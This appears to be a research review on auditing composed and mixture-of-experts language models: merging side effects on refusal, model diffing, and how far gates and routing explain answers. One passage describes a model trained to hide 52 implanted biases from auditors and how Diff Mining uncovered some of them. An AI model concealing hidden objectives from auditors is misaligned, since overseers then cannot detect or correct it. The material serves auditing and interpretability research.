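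Rivadeneira Quintero had also screened the modules, adding a new one only if it changed no answers on the practice questions for any module in the model, including its own. In Gemma, no multiplication module passed this check alongside the object-tracking modules. Either the multiplication module got its own answers wrong, or the tracking module's answers changed. Some of these modules had shown no side effects when tested alone, so the conflict appeared only when they were joined.

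The measure can also miss harm. Of 45 finished modules, four had side effects large enough to break the experiment's rules. One of the four, a multiplication module for Gemma, lowered the IFEval score for following instructions by 2.2 points but caused no divergence on the Wikipedia text, so adding up divergences would have predicted no harm from it. None of the 23 tests measured refusal of harmful requests, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about safety.

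The predictions worked because the gates close completely. A softmax gate in BTS never closes completely, and BAR performs best when all five experts process every token. Developers who want test results from the parts to hold for the whole model could build specialists that stay off outside their own tasks, but this would lose much of the cooperation that is the reason for joining specialists in one network. Even gates that can close completely may open by mistake when a prompt resembles the module's task.

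### Refusal after merging

Safety behaviours can also damage one another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Gemma-3-1B, one to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and the other to refuse harmful prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. They then merged the two copies' weights using four methods.

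| Model | Correct harm grades | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Four merged models | 0.6–12.9% | 81.1–85.3% | 72.9–81.0% |

Refusal mostly survived merging, while grading fell below the 25% expected from guessing. An auditor who tested only refusal would have passed all four merged models. In every layer, refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as grading training had, and Choudhary and colleagues think this imbalance decided which behaviour survived. The two sets of changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they did not simply cancel each other out.

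They tested the explanation by giving both specialists the same amount of training data. Three of the four methods still produced models that graded at most 10.5% of prompts correctly. The fourth rose to 20.0% but refused only 29.2% of harmful prompts. The imbalance in training data therefore matters, but may not be the only cause.

Merging overwrites the parts, so this result applies less directly to frozen specialists. It is still relevant because every merged model used about half or more of the attention heads that the grading specialist had relied on, yet could no longer grade. An auditor who finds the right components present and active therefore can't conclude from this alone that they still work.

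*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) is closer to the designs in which specialists contribute feed-forward blocks. It copied weights from models trained to refuse harmful requests into matching models without that training. Copying feed-forward weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying attention weights. But the blocks interacted, and copying more of them did not always increase refusal, so an auditor can't assume that each safe block makes the whole model safer. For merged models, Song and Zheng recommend adversarial testing of the finished model, because combining weights may create new weaknesses. This seems sensible for composed models too.

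### The number of models to test

Testing the whole model is manageable if there is only one. FlexOlmo's full version has seven optional experts, so the same parts can form $2^7 = 128$ models. If each expert also has an old and a new version, the number rises to $3^7 = 2{,}187$. Changing how many experts process each token multiplies it again.

BAR has four optional experts, so there are 16 possible models. Morrison and colleagues report safety scores for eight of them: the initial model, the four experts separately, and three larger combinations. That is unusually thorough, but it leaves half untested, including every combination of the safety expert with one or two others.

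A developer could run an automatic test on all 128 models, but probably could not pay people to search each one for weaknesses. Testing just the public model, each expert alone and each pair would take 29 tests ($1 + 7 + 21$), but would miss any problem that appears only when three or more experts are combined.

A developer can limit which combinations anyone is allowed to run. If data owners leave one at a time, the developer can prepare for the first departure by testing the full model and the seven versions with one owner missing, and then for the second with six more tests. This takes far fewer than 128 tests, but the developer has to keep testing for as long as owners can leave. A jointly trained model has only one configuration to test, but owners can't opt out of it as easily.

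### Comparing a specialist with its seed

Separation does help auditors, because they can compare each specialist with the seed, the model it was before its extra training. They can then search for what changed instead of searching everything the specialist does. Researchers call this model diffing.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do it using only the scores that two models give to possible next tokens. For a text $x$ and a possible next token $v$, they calculate

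$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where $\ell$ is a model's score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. They do this at 30 positions in each of about 1,000 ordinary web texts, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and count which tokens appear most often. A model trained on documents about baking may favour "cake" slightly even in a text about something else. This tendency is too weak to show in its answers, but it becomes visible over 30,000 positions.

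The researchers tested Diff Mining on a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters that others had given 52 biases and then trained to conceal them. One was a tendency to put chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. In an earlier contest with a model of this kind, some teams failed to find the hidden objective after tens of hours. A single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Spanish and multilingual texts revealed a further bias, towards naming colours in Spanish answers, so what an auditor finds depends on the text used for the comparison.

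An auditor can find a token related to a bias without identifying the bias. The list included "math", which Kocher and colleagues match to a habit of reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. But they knew the 52 biases in advance. An auditor who didn't would learn only that something about mathematics had changed, which is expected in a mathematics specialist.

Other methods recover more detail. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska et al., 2026) gives the tuned model deliberately vague openings and exaggerates the difference between the two models' scores as it writes. The model then states facts from its extra training, and the auditor needs no access to its weights. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) trains a crosscoder, which describes both models' hidden states with one shared list of features, to concentrate on features that differ. In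 ten test models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, it found features that caused the new behaviour, and adjusting them reduced that behaviour.

Most of these experiments use narrow training, such as training on a few false facts, which leaves an unusually clear trace. When Kocher and colleagues mixed in up to two parts of general text for each part of narrow data, the trace became harder to find, though their method still did better than an earlier one. BTS specialists trained on 200 billion tokens, and BAR's experts trained on general examples as well as their own domains. An auditor could miss a small harmful change in such specialists among thousands of expected ones.

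An auditor could also compare the composed model with the seed. Tokens whose scores rise in the composed model but in none of its specialists would suggest that the parts had interacted. None of these papers tries this, although Diff Mining needs only the output scores of two models with the same tokenizer.

### Comparing checkpoints of one joint model

A developer who trains one network on everything can save checkpoints during training and compare those. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the same tools applied to successive checkpoints from a model's first stage of training. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains how a crosscoder can track features in a single model as it learns one task after another, and *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with versions trained on examples and by reinforcement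 learning.

Two models can be compared without sharing a common origin. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which different companies trained separately. The comparison is still easier when the models are closely related. According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), matching features between checkpoints works best when training changes individual features, and less well when it rotates the whole space of hidden states.

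Auditors can therefore compare a joint model with an earlier version too, but separate specialists make it easier to trace a change to its cause. The difference between a specialist and its seed comes from one known body of data, whereas the difference between two checkpoints of a joint model comes from everything the network learned in between. Kocher and colleagues partly separated such a mixture in a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and Python comments, by grouping the tokens that tended to rise together. One group was about baking and another mostly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

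The developer of a jointly trained model can also check a suspect dataset by training a temporary copy of a checkpoint on that dataset alone and comparing the copy with the original. This gives much the same evidence as a permanent specialist, but only for datasets that someone already thought to check.

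## Whether the gates explain the model's answers

Suppose a BTS model solves a school maths problem, and the mathematics specialist has a gate of 0.9 as the model writes the result. Someone checking the answer can see directly from the gate which part of the model was active, but not how much that part contributed or what it computed. Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that looking at the active specialists makes the model's behaviour easy to understand.

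Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) make a more modest claim in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. Their router, designed for easy inspection, compares each token with one reference vector per expert, so anyone can see why it picked a particular expert. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain what the expert then computes.

### The gate plots in BTS

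Zhang and colleagues plotted the gates of the last stitch layer while the model worked on prompts from several benchmarks. On a GSM8K problem, the mathematics specialist had the highest gate throughout the answer, and the other gates were close to zero. On a translation task, the multilingual specialist and the seed model shared most of the weight, and each led at different points in the text.

They also built prompts that change subject partway through, from translation to school mathematics to general knowledge. The weight moved from the seed and the multilingual specialist to the mathematics specialist, then back to the seed. The stitch layers evidently shift the weight to suit the kind of text within a single prompt, which a router that picks one specialist for the whole prompt can't do.

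The evidence is thin. The plots cover one sampled prompt per task and two prompts that change subject. Those two prompts consist of ready-made questions and answers, so their plots show the gates while the model processes existing text, not while it generates its own. Each plotted line also summarises 3,072 gates, one for each dimension of the hidden state.

Looking only at the last stitch layer is a bigger problem, because the hub has already collected the specialists' states once, after layer 10. Suppose the mathematics specialist supplied 60% of the state that entered the hub's layer 11, and the last stitch layer then gave the hub's own state a gate of 0.9. A reader of the plot would credit the seed model and miss the mathematics specialist's earlier contribution. A reader could also give the mathematics specialist too much credit, since its final state may carry information that the hub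 passed on from the code specialist.

Another limit is that BTS calculates the gates from the hub's hidden state alone. Nothing the mathematics specialist computes after layer 10 reaches the hub before the last stitch layer sets its gates, so for any given token those gates would be the same whether the specialist's last ten layers worked perfectly or produced nonsense. A high gate shows that the hub's state resembles states for which relying on the specialist helped in training, but the specialist may still have got this problem wrong.

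Finally, Zhang and colleagues altered no gates in this analysis, so it can't show how closing the mathematics gate would change an answer.

### From a gate to a contribution

A gate multiplies a vector, so the size of the result depends on the vector's length as much as on the gate. A gate of 0.9 on a vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.9, but a gate of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds one of length 2.

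*Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) reports that experts with large gates can indeed produce short outputs. It therefore measures the importance of an expert for a token as

$$c = g\,\lVert e \rVert$$

where $g$ is the gate and $e$ is the expert's output. *REAP the Experts* (2025) averages the same product over the tokens that an expert processes, to decide which experts a developer can delete. Because the average leaves out all other tokens, an expert that seldom runs but adds a lot when it does still gets a high score. Counting how often each expert runs would miss it.

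Direction matters as well. Suppose the model is choosing between answers A and B, and moving the hidden state in direction $d$ raises A's score relative to B's. An expert then shifts the choice by

$$g\,(d \cdot e)$$

If $d$ is (1, 0), an expert with a gate of 0.9 and an output of (1, 0) shifts the choice by 0.9. An expert with a gate of 0.1 and an output of (0, 20) adds a longer vector, (0, 2), but has no effect on the choice because that vector is perpendicular to $d$.

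For BTS, a researcher could calculate approximately how far each specialist's final state pushed the model towards one token over another. This is possible at the last stitch layer because little more than the output layer comes after it, and the result would be much nearer to an explanation than the gate is. At earlier stitch layers the calculation is less reliable, because the remaining layers transform whatever each specialist adds.

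### Where a domain's tokens go

The routing analysis of Nexus, which derives each expert's router row from a summary of that expert's training data, uses a larger sample than the BTS plots. Gritsch and colleagues passed 512 samples from each domain through a model whose router picks one of four specialised experts for each token in each layer.

| Source of the text | Tokens that reached the matching expert |
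|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 69.8% |
| Books | 64.7% |
| Scientific papers | 63.0% |
| General web pages | 40.9% |

The router picks the matching expert clearly more often than the 25% expected by chance. But a shared block copied from the seed model also processes every token, so no expert handles its domain alone. The experts also weren't frozen, because the whole model trained on about 40 billion more tokens after they were joined.

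A share of 100% wouldn't be ideal, because many tokens don't belong to any particular domain. Falke and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the language of each token in their eight-language Wikipedia data, and it was right only 79% of the time, even though every language had its own script.

The shares also depend on how the developers mix the training data. In a smaller Nexus model, 27.6% of web-page tokens reached the web-page expert when the mix followed the sizes of the datasets, compared with 71.1% when every domain had equal weight. Test scores hardly changed, so the share is a poor measure of how much the model relies on an expert. Similarly, the code expert that the team added later received most of the code tokens but left the model only about as good at code as the seed model.

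In FlexOlmo, mathematical text tends to activate the mathematics expert, and other domains follow the same pattern. Shi and colleagues also found that the public expert is often active. They think this is because each owner's expert learned to complement the public one. The combination of active experts differs from layer to layer, so several blocks together produce an answer about mathematics.

The experiment described earlier, which removed FlexOlmo's news expert, gives better evidence than any of these shares because it is an intervention. It shows that the expert contributes to news writing on average, but not why the model wrote a particular sentence.

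### What a router responds to

Routing follows subject matter for a simple reason. A standard router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. Wang and colleagues (Xi Wang's group, not the one behind EMO) state this as a bound. For two tokens with hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ and a router matrix $P$,

$$\lVert P h_i - P h_j \rVert \le a\,\lVert \Pi (h_i - h_j) \rVert + r$$

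The left side is the difference between the two tokens' scores. On the right side, $\Pi$ keeps only the few directions in which hidden states vary most, $a$ measures how strongly the router responds to those directions, and $r$ is a remainder that is usually small. When two hidden states are close in those directions, the right side is small, so the scores must be close too.

Tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores, but so can tokens with very different hidden states, because a router can ignore the ways in which they differ. Wang and colleagues saw both patterns in five models. They conclude that understanding why experts specialise is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which researchers have not managed even for networks without a router.

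They took solutions by 60 reasoning models to 30 competition math problems and recorded which experts in three MoEs handled 80% of each solution's tokens. The experts overlapped by about 60%, whether the solutions came from two models solving the same problem or one model solving different problems. Which model wrote a solution affected the routing about as much as which problem it solved, so someone who saw only the list of experts would struggle to tell what the text was about.

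Routing can also change once a model starts writing. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a hard exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model read them, but the patterns diverged as it wrote its answer to the question. A prompt's routing is therefore a poor guide to the reply's routing, which is a reason to be cautious about the BTS plots of prompts that change subject.

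The bound also applies to composed models, because it requires only a router that multiplies a hidden state by a matrix, and the routers in BTS, FlexOlmo and BAR all do this. When each specialist is assigned a domain, the gate still measures the position of a hidden state. We do know more about the specialist itself, because we know what data trained it.

### Many topics in one expert

Parts without assigned domains are harder to describe. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list (131,072 features for gpt-oss-20b). Many of these features match recognisable ideas, such as medical conditions.

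For each expert, researchers found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, described each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered a single subject, its 20 features would all fall into one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. The average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the smaller OLMoE. One expert responded both to a type of instruction in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices.

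Lasy and colleagues suggest two causes. Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other, and load balancing over small batches spreads text on one subject across many experts.

A language model then wrote a description of each expert based on its features, and a second language model used the description to predict which passages would activate the expert. F1 scores these predictions by combining the share of predicted activations that were right with the share of real activations that were predicted, and its maximum is 1. The descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, while lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34. Always predicting that the expert is active would score 0.26, so the descriptions are informative but far from complete.

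*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports much more optimistic results, with scores above 0.8 for most experts in three models. Lasy and colleagues explain that its test was easier. Half of the passages in that test activated the expert, compared with 15% in theirs, so always answering yes would score 0.67. The test also drew its examples from the passages that activated each expert most strongly. When Lasy and colleagues ran the paper's method on their own test, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE.

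I expect experts with assigned domains to be more coherent than this. Neither of the suggested causes applies while a specialist trains alone on data that people have chosen, and a code specialist is unlikely to learn about spices. EMO's topic clusters show that even a jointly trained router can follow subjects if it is trained to. Running RouterInterp on FlexOlmo would test my expectation directly. If I am right, the features that predict its mathematics expert should fall into far fewer than 11 groups.

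Assigned labels also have limits. Each specialist inherits all the seed's general abilities, and "mathematics" covers many separate skills. BAR's mathematics expert changed how the model responded to harmful requests, which its name does not suggest. RouterInterp describes when a router picks an expert, so even a perfect description would not explain what the expert does with the token.

### What happens when researchers change the routing

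A researcher has to change a route to learn whether it matters. *What Gets Activated* (2026), for example, measures an expert's effect by altering its routing score and comparing the model's predictions before and after. Most tests of this kind use standard MoEs.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether four common routing statistics predict which experts matter. The statistics were how often an expert runs, its average gate when it does, and the size and variability of its output. At 200 places in a text, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared how much each removal worsened the model's prediction. They tested five layers in each of three models, and none of the four statistics reliably predicted which experts mattered in any layer (60 combinations in all).

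The expert's gate for the specific token did slightly better. It predicted the damage in the last layer of OLMoE, where the average difference was 0.23 standard deviations, but not in the other layers tested or in the other two models. Engmann and colleagues did not test the gate multiplied by the length of the output.

Engmann and colleagues explain their results by arguing that most of the experts are redundant. In the first ten of OLMoE's 16 layers, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average error by less than 0.083, which is like reducing the probability of the correct token by less than 8%. In the last layer, the same removal reduced it by about 35%. Composed models may have less redundancy. BAR lost most of its mathematical ability when it ran three experts instead of four, so its gates could be more informative than those in the models Engmann and colleagues tested.

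Replacing an expert can also cause later layers to switch to different experts. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced active experts in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 and tried to predict how the gap between two answers' scores would change. Predictions based on derivatives, which measure the response to very small changes, often failed because of these switches. When the team prevented the switches, the average error on Qwen3.6 fell from 0.055 to 0.0002. Their own method estimates the effect of the switches and reduced the error by 22% to 63%, depending on the model and the questions, but it currently takes more computation than making the change and running the model.

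FlexOlmo picks four of eight experts in every layer, so replacing one could cause the same kind of switching. BTS always runs all its models, so the effect of a small change to one of its gates should be easier to predict.

Steering experiments show that routing can be only loosely tied to what a model writes. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) identified the experts that tokens of a certain kind use most in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, then added a fixed bonus to those experts' scores while the model wrote. In one test, they sent the colon in a line of Python code to the experts that usually process the colon in clock times. The share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9% to 79%, whereas it was 2% when they steered towards random experts.

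Steering towards a topic affected the text much less than steering towards a format. A path built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, but their probability reached only 0.83%. A path for money raised the probability of money words 3.6 times, yet the model wrote no more of them than with a random path. Formats probably respond more because a digit makes further digits likely. Steering just the first four tokens made 60% of the text digits.

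Athmaram and colleagues also tested the choice of expert separately from the size of its gate. With a gate of 0.42, about what a top-ranked expert normally gets, the religion experts made religious words 3.45 times as likely as usual, while random experts had no such effect. With a gate of 0.125, the religion experts had no measurable effect. So the gate sets the size of a change whose direction depends on the expert.

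But the experts' topic labels often failed to predict the effect of steering. Steering had a strong effect for only two of the nine topics, religion and money, and a weak effect for law. Steering towards the experts for nature words made religious words more likely and nature words less likely. Athmaram and colleagues had matched experts to topics by recording which experts the router chose for each topic's words, much as someone reading gate plots matches specialists to tasks.

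Labels can predict effects well when the experts are simple enough. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) studies a model of about 80 million parameters, in which each expert detects one direction in the hidden state and adds a multiple of another. Ternovtsii and Bilak labelled each expert by the words its output makes more likely. Blocking an expert labelled as geographic lowered the probability of place names and similar words by 23% on relevant prompts, while blocking a random expert changed nothing. But only about 15% of the experts had a single clear meaning. A BTS specialist has 2.7 billion parameters, so results from such simple experts don't tell us much about it.

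These experiments suggest a way to test BTS. A researcher could close the mathematics gate on a set of mathematics problems, close the code gate on the same problems as a control, and have the model write full answers each time. The gates would have to close after both layer 10 and layer 20, because the specialist's work reaches the hub at both points. The researcher would also have to decide whether the other gates stay as they are or grow to take up the closed gate's weight. In the earlier worked example, closing the mathematics gate leaves the hub with a state of (0.2, 0.1) in the first case and (1, 0.5) in the second. If closing the mathematics gate spoiled the answers in both cases and closing the code gate did not, the gate plots would help explain the model's answers.

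### What the same tools find in a single network

Researchers can look inside a jointly trained dense network even though it has no gates between specialists. Sparse autoencoders need only hidden states, which every transformer has. Kassem and colleagues trained crosscoders and used them to identify features that caused a new behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a plot of gates. Researchers have also changed dense networks' internal states directly. Athmaram and colleagues cite studies in which researchers traced the recall of facts to the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, and others in which they steered a model by adding a chosen direction to its hidden states. Steering often works for some behaviours and inputs but not for others.

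These tools can describe much finer detail than gates. BTS divides its computation among four models, while a sparse autoencoder may offer tens of thousands of features. But the features are less dependable, because a sparse autoencoder only approximates the hidden state, while a gate is an exact number that the model uses. In one layer of gpt-oss-20b, the autoencoders that Lasy and colleagues used missed about a fifth of the variation. They also say that the method has helped researchers discover unexpected features but is not the best way to detect a concept they already have in mind.

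Composed models still need interpretability tools, because each BTS specialist is itself a dense network. A gate can help researchers choose which of the four to examine first, which could save a good deal of work, but finding out how the mathematics specialist solved a problem takes the same methods as in any other network. A sparse autoencoder trained on the specialist alone might also fit less well after stitching, because the specialist's later layers then process states that the hub has altered.
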